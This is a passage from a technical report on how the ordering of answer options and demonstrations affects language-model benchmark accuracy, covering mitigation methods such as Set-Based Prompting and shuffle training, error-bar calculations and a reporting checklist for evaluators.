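The loss is greatest on negated questions, where the ordinary model scored 68.0% and the model with separate encoding scored 44.4%. When asked which option does *not* belong to the family of electromagnetic waves, the model with separate encoding chose X-rays instead of sound. Its vector for "X-rays" contains no information about the word "not", so the final step probably matches the vector to the general topic. The model also confused similar requests, such as checking an alarm and setting one.

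### Hiding the options from one another

Set-Based Prompting keeps the question available to every option and removes only the order. McIlroy-Young, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, describe how it works:

1. The prompt lists the options without letters or numbers, which would reintroduce an order.
2. The software gives the first token of every option the same position number, so that "Venus" and "Mercury" both come directly after the question.
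3. It changes the attention mask so that tokens in an option can draw on the question and on earlier tokens in the same option, but not on other options.
4. Tokens after the options can draw on everything.

Attention adds up weighted vectors, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The order of the options could therefore affect the output only through the position numbers and the mask. Both are now the same for every order, so the model's probabilities must be too. Tiny hardware rounding differences can still change an answer when two options are almost tied, but Liu and colleagues found this in at most 0.06% of pairs of orders.

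McIlroy-Young and colleagues first tested Set-Based Prompting on models that had not been trained on the kind of input it produces. They compared each model's MMLU accuracy using the method with the unmodified model's accuracy in all 24 orders. For the Llama 2 models, accuracy with Set-Based Prompting was within or above the middle half of the 24 results. For Llama 3, it was about as low as in the worst order.

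Later work suggests that training can prevent most of this loss in accuracy. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, report that fine-tuning on prompts in this format improved accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, two of them different from the training task. In the study of eight methods, tree attention, which uses the same mask and numbering, lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points when added to an already trained model but did not lower it when used during training.

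The options can't influence one another's vectors, but the model can still compare them at the end because the final token draws on all of them. On questions with words such as "most", "best" or "first", where comparison should matter, the model trained with tree attention scored 67.6% and the ordinary model 66.5%, so hiding the options from one another did no visible harm.

The method also works on other kinds of input. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues applied it to four demonstrations in a test of financial sentiment, accuracy was often higher than the share of questions the ordinary model got right in at least one of two orders. With ten retrieved documents, splitting them into a few groups worked best, as this reduced the order effect without making the input too different from the model's training data.

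The main obstacle is access, because the software has to change the model's internal calculations. Each family of models also needs its own version of the software. Evaluators can't use the method on a closed model unless the provider builds it in.

### Training on shuffled options

Shuffle training puts a question's answer options in a new random order each time the question appears during training and updates the answer key to match. The trained model needs only one call per question, but the method requires the ability to train the model.

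Khan and Logesh L trained Laya further on 2,818 questions and included an ablation, which is a comparison that removes one ingredient. Here the ingredient was shuffling:

| Version of Laya | Flip rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Further training, options in a fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% |
| Further training, options shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Further training, options shuffled and hidden from one another | 0.5% | 86.0% |

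Most of the improvement came from training on similar questions. Training without shuffling reduced the flip rate by 14.4 points, and adding shuffling reduced it by a further 4.2 points (95% interval 2.2 to 6.4).

Even the 4.2 figure is less certain than its interval suggests, because the interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the flip rates were 7.2%, 7.9%, 9.3% and 9.6% with shuffling, and 8.6%, 11.4% and 13.8% without. The averages differ by only 2.8 points, and the best run without shuffling had a lower flip rate than two of the four runs with it. The gain in accuracy also may not carry over to real messages, since a language model wrote both the training and the test questions.

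The larger study gives clearer evidence that shuffling itself helps. After four passes through the training data, Liu and colleagues' model had an accuracy drop of 9.5 points with shuffling and 14.2 points with a fixed order. But after a single pass, the drop was only 10.4 points. Accuracy on the three test sets least like the training data also fell, from 59.5% after one pass to 57.1% after four passes with shuffling. Repeating the data seems to cause overfitting, which cancels much of the benefit of new orders.

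Training on shuffled options can also leave a hidden bias towards certain slots. Khan and Logesh L gave the models 12 options with identical descriptions, so that only the slot and a randomly assigned letter differed. The released Laya gave the most probable slot 4.9 times the probability of the least probable one. The ratio was 2.2 after shuffled training, 1.4 after training in a fixed order, and 1.2 when the options were also hidden from one another.

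### Instructions and demonstrations

Users of a closed model who can't afford several calls per question can change only the prompt. Simple instructions have not worked well. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, its RStd on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1. The alternative prompts in the legal cases did not reliably help much either.

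*The Order Effect* tests whether demonstrations make GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old, less sensitive to order. The researchers ran five tasks in the original order and in a shuffled one, first without demonstrations and then with two to five. The table shows the F1 score for the original order, then for the shuffled one. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and its maximum is 1.

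| Task | GPT-4o, none | GPT-4o, with demonstrations | GPT-4o mini, none | GPT-4o mini, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether two sentences mean the same | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.65 → 0.66 |
| Pick the answer people prefer (WebGPT) | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.48 |
| Find the most relevant passage (MSMARCO) | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.48 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.42 |
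| Answer MMLU questions | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.74 → 0.75 |
| Answer medical exam questions | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.66 → 0.64 |

With demonstrations, GPT-4o mini no longer lost points on MMLU after shuffling, but its loss on WebGPT grew from 5 points to 7. Demonstrations didn't change either model's loss on MSMARCO.

The smaller changes in the table may be noise, since the paper reports no repeated runs in the same order. Part of the loss on MSMARCO may come from gaps in the numbered list of passages. Some questions had fewer than ten passages, and the empty places came last in the original order. Shuffling could move them into the middle, as it did in the paper's sample prompt, where the numbering skips from 1 to 3 and from 6 to 8.

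Demonstrations can also introduce a new bias. Zheng and colleagues found that the 30-billion-parameter Llama was biased against option C without demonstrations and towards it with five. *The Order Effect* reports that a model picked up the pattern when the correct answer was always in the same position. Evaluators should therefore spread the correct answers in the demonstrations over all positions.

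### Long lists and long tasks

Shortening the list can reduce the problem before any other method comes in. Liu and colleagues gave their model the same 200 requests from a dataset called MASSIVE with between 4 and 60 options, each time adding wrong options to the shorter list. The accuracy drops, in points, were:

| Options | No method | 8 random orders | All rotations | Shuffle training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
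| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| 60 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 11.8 |

Some of this growth occurs because the test used more orders for longer lists. Even so, using eight random orders removed about three-quarters of the drop at 60 options, slightly better than using 60 rotations. Shuffle training did not help with more than four options. Only the methods that make order irrelevant by design kept the drop at zero.

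Small effects also compound when a task needs several decisions in a row. On 190 Mind2Web tasks with at least five steps, the researchers measured how often existing models had got every step right so far. For Mammoth, a 27-billion-parameter model and the most robust of the ten, worst-case success was 88.8% of average success at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. This is close to the 55% expected if each step independently kept 88.8%. By the tenth step, two different option orders led Mammoth to different sequences of choices 46.6% of the time. For the other nine models, the figure was above 50%.

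These figures don't include the effect of earlier mistakes on later choices. At every step, the model received the correct earlier actions, even when it had chosen wrongly itself. In real use, a wrong click leads to a different page, and the model must make its later choices from there.

### Stable answers can still be wrong

Software could easily achieve perfect order invariance by sorting the options alphabetically before every call, but this wouldn't remove the model's position bias. The flip rate would be zero because the model would always receive the options in the same order, and a model that favours the first option would still favour Mercury over Venus every time.

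Methods that reduce order sensitivity can also make a model give the same wrong answer in every order. In one of Khan and Logesh L's test items, a customer writes in Bengali about a server error while uploading an image, and the model has to choose a department. The released Laya answered "billing", "technical" and "other" in three different orders, so it was right once. After shuffle training, it answered "billing" in all three, which was wrong each time.

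An order-sensitive model can be more accurate than an order-invariant one, even if only the questions it gets right in every order are counted. Across the seven datasets, Mammoth was right in every order tested on 82.2% of questions. A 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained with tree attention gave the same answers in every order and was right on 74.3%. Invariance to order also doesn't remove other biases. Laya was still biased toward some option names when its options were hidden from one another and had identical descriptions.

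To tell whether a method worked, a developer should compare both accuracy and flip rate on the same questions before and after applying it. Testing too few orders can miss many of the questions on which a model changes its answer. Among the 12-option questions on which Laya changed its answer over six random orders, two orders revealed the change in only 48% and four revealed it in 82%.

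## Judging a benchmark score obtained with a fixed order

Readers of a published benchmark score usually can't rerun the test in other orders. The test may have put the same list of demonstrations before every question and kept the answer options in their canonical order. How much the fixed order matters depends on the claim the score is used to support. The same score can be a good estimate of a model's average accuracy, weak evidence that the model beats another by a point, and a poor guide to which questions it can answer.

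### How much demonstration order moves a score

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts two early studies that found very large effects. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reported that GPT-3's accuracy could vary by tens of percentage points when only the order of the demonstrations changed. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu and colleagues, 2022) reported that, depending on the order, a model could come close to the best results of the time or do little better than random guessing.

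Li and colleagues tested 15 newer models and found much smaller effects. For each model and dataset, they drew ten sets of 8 to 28 demonstrations, put each set in ten orders, and scored all 100 prompts on the same 500 questions. The spread among the ten orders of one set measures the effect of order. The spread among the ten sets in one order measures the effect of choosing different demonstrations. The table gives these standard deviations in percentage points:

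| Model | Different orders | Different demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.97 | 2.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 |

On average, changing the order moved scores almost as much as changing the demonstrations did. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the scores from two randomly chosen orders differ by a little over 2 points on average. Larger models tended to vary less, except for Llama 3, which varied by 2.77 points in the 8B version and 1.84 in the 1B version. Some of GPT-5 nano's variation may come from differences between runs rather than the order. The study did not include full-size frontier models, so 2 points is only a rough estimate for them.

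The effect also depends on the task. It was smallest on the GSM8K mathematics problems, at 1.39 points, which is consistent with Paruchuri and colleagues' finding of no reliable effect there.

Adding demonstrations does not always make order less important. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 demonstrations and measured accuracy in five random orders. On classification tasks, the spread stayed small. On reasoning tasks, where each demonstration included a worked solution, the spread grew as the number of demonstrations increased. The researchers then repeated the test with a new sample of demonstrations and found these standard deviations, in points:

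| Model and test | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

Only Qwen2.5-14B shows steady growth. A standard deviation estimated from five orders is also very imprecise, since the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. The table is good evidence that order can still matter with many worked solutions, but weaker evidence that it matters more as their number grows.

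The content of the demonstrations can change how much their order matters. When Llama-3.1-8B received solutions it had written itself, its standard deviation across orders fell to between 0.7 and 1.6 points, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen solutions with wrong final answers. Its accuracy also rose.

Chung and colleagues also compared two deliberately chosen orders of the same demonstrations. One moved gradually between related solutions, while the other kept related solutions near each other but changed direction abruptly. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-5.2 solved 80.4% of the geometry problems with the gradual order and 72.7% with the abrupt one. With 128 demonstrations, it solved 75.1% and 74.5%. A recent closed model can show a large difference between two orders, but here the difference nearly disappeared with more demonstrations.

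### Why tuning the order on test data inflates a score

Suppose an evaluator tries ten demonstration orders on the test questions and reports the best score. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will be about 3.1 points above their average. Part of this advantage arises because the best order happens to suit these questions. If this chance fit accounts for half of the variance in scores, about 1.5 of the 3.1 points will remain on new questions.

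The comparison with other models also becomes unfair if they did not get the same number of attempts. Two equally good models would appear to differ by about 3 points if one had ten attempts and the other had one.

An evaluator can tune the order fairly by choosing it on separate data. Li and colleagues scored 128 random orders on up to 1,000 development questions, then tested the best one on 500 other questions. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the order that scored highest on the test questions. Reaching 95% took 64 to 100 orders on tasks where the model writes out an answer. About 250 development questions were enough for both kinds of task.

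These percentages may overstate the method's effectiveness. If the average order scores 80% and the best scores 83%, the average order already reaches 96% of the best score. Better evidence for the method is that the chosen orders still scored well above the average order on the test questions. However, the advantage did not carry over between datasets. The best order for GSM8K did about as well as a random one on MATH, another set of mathematics problems, and vice versa.

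*PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) separates the steps more strictly. Its program searches for good orders on training data, picks one on validation data, and only then scores it on test data. For Qwen2.5-7B with 32 demonstrations, one version of the method averaged 76.9% accuracy over five classification tasks, compared with 74.3% for the static baseline. The gain ranged from 0.5 to 7.5 points across tasks. Because the test questions weren't used to choose the order, this is a fair estimate of what tuning achieves, but someone who uses the same model with another order should not expect the same accuracy.

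### Stable scores can hide unstable answers

Reordering the answer options can change many answers while leaving the score almost the same. In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight video models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks, using 500 questions from each and ten option orders per question. The flip rate ranged from 41% to 66% across models and benchmarks, but no score moved by more than 5.8 points. Within a run, the models always gave the same answer when an order was repeated, so sampling noise doesn't explain the flips.

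The score stays stable because gains and losses largely cancel. Suppose a new order changes the result on 200 of 1,000 questions, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The typical net difference is then √200, or about 14 questions, which is 1.4 percentage points.

This cancellation depends on how the evaluator reorders the options. Zhu and colleagues shuffled the options separately for each question in nine of their ten arrangements, so a preference for one position helped on some questions and hurt on others. Moving every correct answer to the same position can change the score much more. One early Llama model scored 27 points higher on MMLU with every correct answer at A than with every correct answer at D.

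Individual answers can change with the order even when the score is stable. Of the answers that were correct in one order, 39% were wrong in at least one of the others. Using another order could therefore substantially change a list of questions that a model "can solve", an analysis of its mistakes, or a subset of questions selected for difficulty. The most common answer over the ten orders was more stable, and differed from only 9% of the correct answers from a single order.

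An evaluator who has the model's probabilities can use a single run to identify the answers most likely to change when the order changes. Zhu and colleagues did this using the margin between the model's top answers. Among the fifth of questions with the smallest margins, 90% of answers changed, compared with 49% among the rest. Even a large margin did not guarantee a stable answer in these models.

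Very high accuracy can also make a model look insensitive to order. *Bits or permutations* (Tamba, 2026) tested four models on every answer order and could detect position bias only where base accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%. Above that range, the models gave too few wrong answers for order to make a visible difference. The exact limits are uncertain because the study covered only four models.

### Familiarity with the canonical order

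A model may have been trained on a benchmark with the options in their canonical order. It could then have learned which letter or position goes with a question, and lose accuracy when the options move. An evaluator can look for this by comparing the score in the canonical order with the average over shuffled orders.

Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, made this comparison on two image-classification datasets, one with 62 possible labels and one with 100. They used 2,000 images from each, with and without map coordinates, and three shuffled orders. The differences in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

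| Model | Comparisons | Canonical order minus average of shuffled orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | +1.1 to +1.5 |
| Jev-1.14 | 4 | −1.8 to +0.8 |
| Six open-weight models | 24 | −0.9 to +1.3 |

Only GPT-6 Luna did better in the canonical order in all four comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because the same images appear with and without coordinates. The gain was also only 1.4 to 2.8 times the standard deviation among the shuffled orders, which is a rough estimate because it comes from three orders.

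Even if the gain is real, familiarity is only one possible cause. GPT-6 Luna has a strong position bias, and the canonical order may suit it. In a separate four-option test, the model chose the first option 97% of the time. Wongso and colleagues could not tell the two explanations apart. An evaluator could try by scoring the model in many unpublished fixed orders. If the model scores as well in several of them as in the canonical order, familiarity becomes an unlikely explanation. Newly written questions would provide another control, because the model can't have learned their original order.

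Some papers report much larger losses after shuffling. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several correct options, keeps the options in a fixed canonical order. Shuffling them once lowered the scores of all three models tested, and Claude 3 Haiku lost 24 points on the strictest measure. The paper suggests that models have learned to rely on position. A single shuffle can't show whether that explanation is right or the shuffled order was unusually hard.

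*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini lost 27 to 45 points on medical questions after one shuffle of the answer options. In *The Order Effect*, the same model lost only about 2 points on medical exam questions. The two papers used different questions and prompts, but a scoring error could also produce a gap this large. If software shuffles the options and then compares the model's letter with the old answer key, even a perfect model will score close to chance. Before accepting a very large drop, a reader should look for evidence that the researchers tested the step that matches each letter to its answer after shuffling.

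The claim that order makes no difference also needs a proper test, because a small study may miss a large difference. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of reasoning models on the US law school admission test, uses an equivalence test with a margin of 2 percentage points. In this test, the evaluator calculates a 90% interval for the difference in score between the two orders and accepts equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2.

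Suppose 80 of 1,000 questions change between right and wrong, and the net difference is 0.3 points. The interval runs from about −1.2 to 1.8 points, so the two scores are equivalent by this standard. If 8 of 100 questions change instead, the margin of error is almost 5 points, and the test can't establish equivalence no matter what the observed difference is.

### When a ranking changes

Models' scores are often close together, so small changes in score can change their rankings. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) found that minor changes to multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU moved models by up to 8 positions. These included changes to the order of the options and to the method of selecting the model's answer, so the figure does not measure the effect of order alone.

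Zhu and colleagues found that, on two of their three benchmarks, nine of the ten option orders ranked InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B one way and the remaining order reversed them. Anyone who ran only that order would have named the wrong leader, judging by the other nine.

In other cases the ranking holds. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) compares two systems that score answers, one of which gives scores that depend on the order of the answers. On two collections, the difference between that system's best and worst order was larger than its average gap to the other system, yet the same system led in all ten orders. This is possible because a lead that averages 1.5 points, for instance, could vary by 2.2 points, from 0.5 to 2.7, without reaching zero.

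However, a system that scores higher under all ten orders may still not be better on new questions, because every order used the same questions. On one of these collections, the range of uncertainty from the choice of questions alone included a gap of zero between the systems.

The chance of a reversal depends on the average gap and on how much the gap varies between orders. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the chance that a random order puts the weaker model ahead is:

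| Average gap | Gap varies by 1 point (SD) | By 2 points | By 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16% | 31% | 37% |
| 2 points | 2% | 16% | 25% |
| 4 points | under 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

The gap between two models' scores varies less when the same orders suit both models. If each model's score varies by 2 points and an order that suits one tends to suit the other equally well, the gap may hardly change. If order affects the two models independently, the gap varies by 2.8 points.

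A few models with well-separated scores can therefore make a benchmark look more robust than it is. *Whose Gold?* (2026) makes this point about the choice of human annotators. Its ranking of six models did not change, but the same score shifts could reorder a larger list with smaller gaps. Six models form 15 pairs, while 50 form 1,225, so at least one close pair in the longer list is likely to swap. A reader should look at the gap between the models they are deciding between, because two whole rankings can correlate highly even when the top models change places.

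A fixed order can also distort the measured effect of another experimental choice. Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of selecting frames from a video. Averaged over ten option orders, Qwen3-VL's lead over Qwen2.5-VL was 4.0, 6.1 or 6.7 points depending on the selection method, a difference of 2.8 points. Within individual orders, that difference ranged from 0.3 to 5.0 points and was statistically significant in only one of the ten. A researcher who used only one order could have concluded that frame selection hardly matters, or that its effect is nearly twice the ten-order average.

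### Working out the error bar

The usual error bar on a benchmark score reflects only the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. Another random set of 1,000 questions of the same kind would typically give a score within a point or two of 80%.

If one demonstration order serves all questions, the score also contains an error from that order. Let *p* be the accuracy, *n* the number of questions, σ the standard deviation between orders, and *k* the number of orders. The total standard error is then approximately

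√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + σ²/*k* ).

The next table assumes an accuracy of 80% and orders that vary by 2 points, close to the average that Li and colleagues found:

| Design | Calls | Error from questions | Error from order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one order | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 questions, one order | 10,000 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 questions, all in the same five orders | 5,000 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
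| 1,000 questions, divided among 20 orders | 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 questions, a separate random order for each | 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Adding questions doesn't remove the error from a shared order, because every new question uses the same order. If that order lowers accuracy by 2 points, a test with 10,000 questions still measures the lowered accuracy, just more precisely than a smaller test would. If each question has a separate order, some orders help and others hurt, so their effects mostly cancel.

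Shuffling separately also costs much less than repeating the whole test. Five full runs take 5,000 calls and still leave a larger error than 1,000 calls spread over 20 orders. Dividing the questions among 20 orders lowers the cost further if the provider charges less for repeated opening text, because the 50 questions in each group share the same demonstrations in the same order. Questions should be assigned to orders at random, and finding the unstable answers still requires running each question in several orders.

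The 2 points in the table probably overstate the shared error in Li and colleagues' data. Order can also change individual answers without favouring right or wrong answers overall, and the effect of these changes on the score shrinks as the number of questions grows. Suppose 100 of their 500 questions had an even chance of being right or wrong in any order. These questions alone would make the score vary by √(100 × 0.25) / 500, or 1 point. If the total variation is 1.97 points, the shared part would be √(1.97² − 1²), or 1.7.

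An evaluator can separate the two parts by randomly dividing the questions into halves and scoring each order on both. An order that is good or bad for the whole test should do well or badly on both halves, so the covariance between the two sets of scores estimates the shared variance. This takes more than a handful of orders because the covariance, like a standard deviation, is imprecise when estimated from only five.

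When comparing two models, the evaluator should calculate the gap between their scores in each order and use the spread of those gaps as the measure of error, because an order that lowers both scores by the same amount doesn't affect the comparison.

Repeating a test with the same demonstration order does not show how much the score depends on that order. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that Qwen3-VL-8B's scores varied by less than 0.5 points over three random seeds, but warns against using this figure to judge whether two models differ, because the questions stayed the same. A reader who sees "80.0 ± 0.3" should therefore check what the evaluator varied between runs.

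### Software and official guidance

Evaluation software has to put the material in some order, even if the evaluator never chooses one. It may keep the dataset's order, shuffle once and reuse the result, or shuffle each question separately. Wongso and colleagues shuffled the labels for each image with a fixed seed in their main test, while *SATA-BENCH* keeps its published order.

A model's own software can add further differences. In the same study by Wongso and colleagues, the settings released with Sieve-31B-v3 use two label orders, while KnowLine-31B's repeat the prompt. A table of scores can therefore include one model's single answer alongside another model's combined answers.

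Agreeing on one default would make scores easier to reproduce, but the chosen order would still be arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem with video frames. Qwen2.5-VL's scores were within 1.2 points of one another under four rules in existing software that all count as "uniform" sampling, but its answers under any two of the rules differed on 12% to 24% of the questions. Matching a published score is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator has reproduced the method. The safest check is to save the complete prompts for a few questions from two runs with different seeds and compare them line by line.

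Official guidance on benchmark evaluations is recent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Its announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary. Another best-practice document, from NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to construct evaluations or interpret their results. Readers therefore have to look for the order plan in the evaluation report itself.

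A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, recommends generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how much of the variation in results comes from different sources, such as question difficulty. NIST demonstrates the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. An evaluator who has run several orders could include order in such a model as another source of variation, instead of adding its error by hand as in the formula above.

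### A checklist for readers

1. **Find out what stayed fixed.** One demonstration order for the whole test adds an error that the number of questions can't reduce. For small and mid-sized models, 2 points is a reasonable first guess at its standard deviation.
2. **Check how the evaluator chose the order.** If the choice depended on test scores, the result is too high. If it depended on separate data, the result describes a tuned prompt.
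3. **Compare the treatment of the models.** Each model should have received the same orders for the same questions and the same number of attempts.
4. **Look at the positions of the correct answers.** If they are uneven, a model that favours a common position gains an advantage. RStd can reveal this when the evaluator has rotated the options.
5. **Compare the gap with its full error.** A lead of 1 point from a single order is weak evidence, even on a very large test.
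6. **Ask whether the claim is about individual answers.** A stable average does not support it, so look for the flip rate and the noise floor.
7. **Check whether the main conclusion holds in each order.** An average can hide an advantage that exists in only one of them.
8. **Look for other places where order enters.** A model judge should have compared each pair in both orders, and unrelated questions should not have shared a conversation.
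9. **Be suspicious of extreme results.** After a drop of 20 points or more from shuffling, check the answer key and the unreadable answers before drawing conclusions about the model.

A report does not need to run every possible order, but it should allow a reader to answer these questions. At a minimum, it should give:

- the order of options, demonstrations and other movable material, or the rule and seed that produced it
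- the number of orders, and whether they varied between questions, runs or models
- the data used to choose an order, if anyone tuned it
- the average score, with an error bar that states which sources of variation it covers
- the main gap between models or conditions in each order, or the range if there are many
- the flip rate on at least a sample of questions, next to the noise floor from the same number of calls
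- the number of unreadable answers in each order
- the exact model version, the software version and the settings.

The evaluator should also publish the orders used. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) found that several measures of order sensitivity depend on which orders the researchers chose. Other researchers can recalculate these measures if they have the prompts and answers.

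Most of this fits in a short paragraph, as in this illustrative example: "Accuracy was 80.0% on 1,000 four-option questions (95% interval 77.4% to 82.6%, accounting for variation in both questions and demonstration order). The software shuffled the options separately for each question and divided the questions at random among 20 demonstration orders. All models received the same prompts, and we chose the orders without using test scores. On a random sample of 200 questions, 14% of answers changed across four option orders, and 3% changed across four repeats of one order. All answers were readable."
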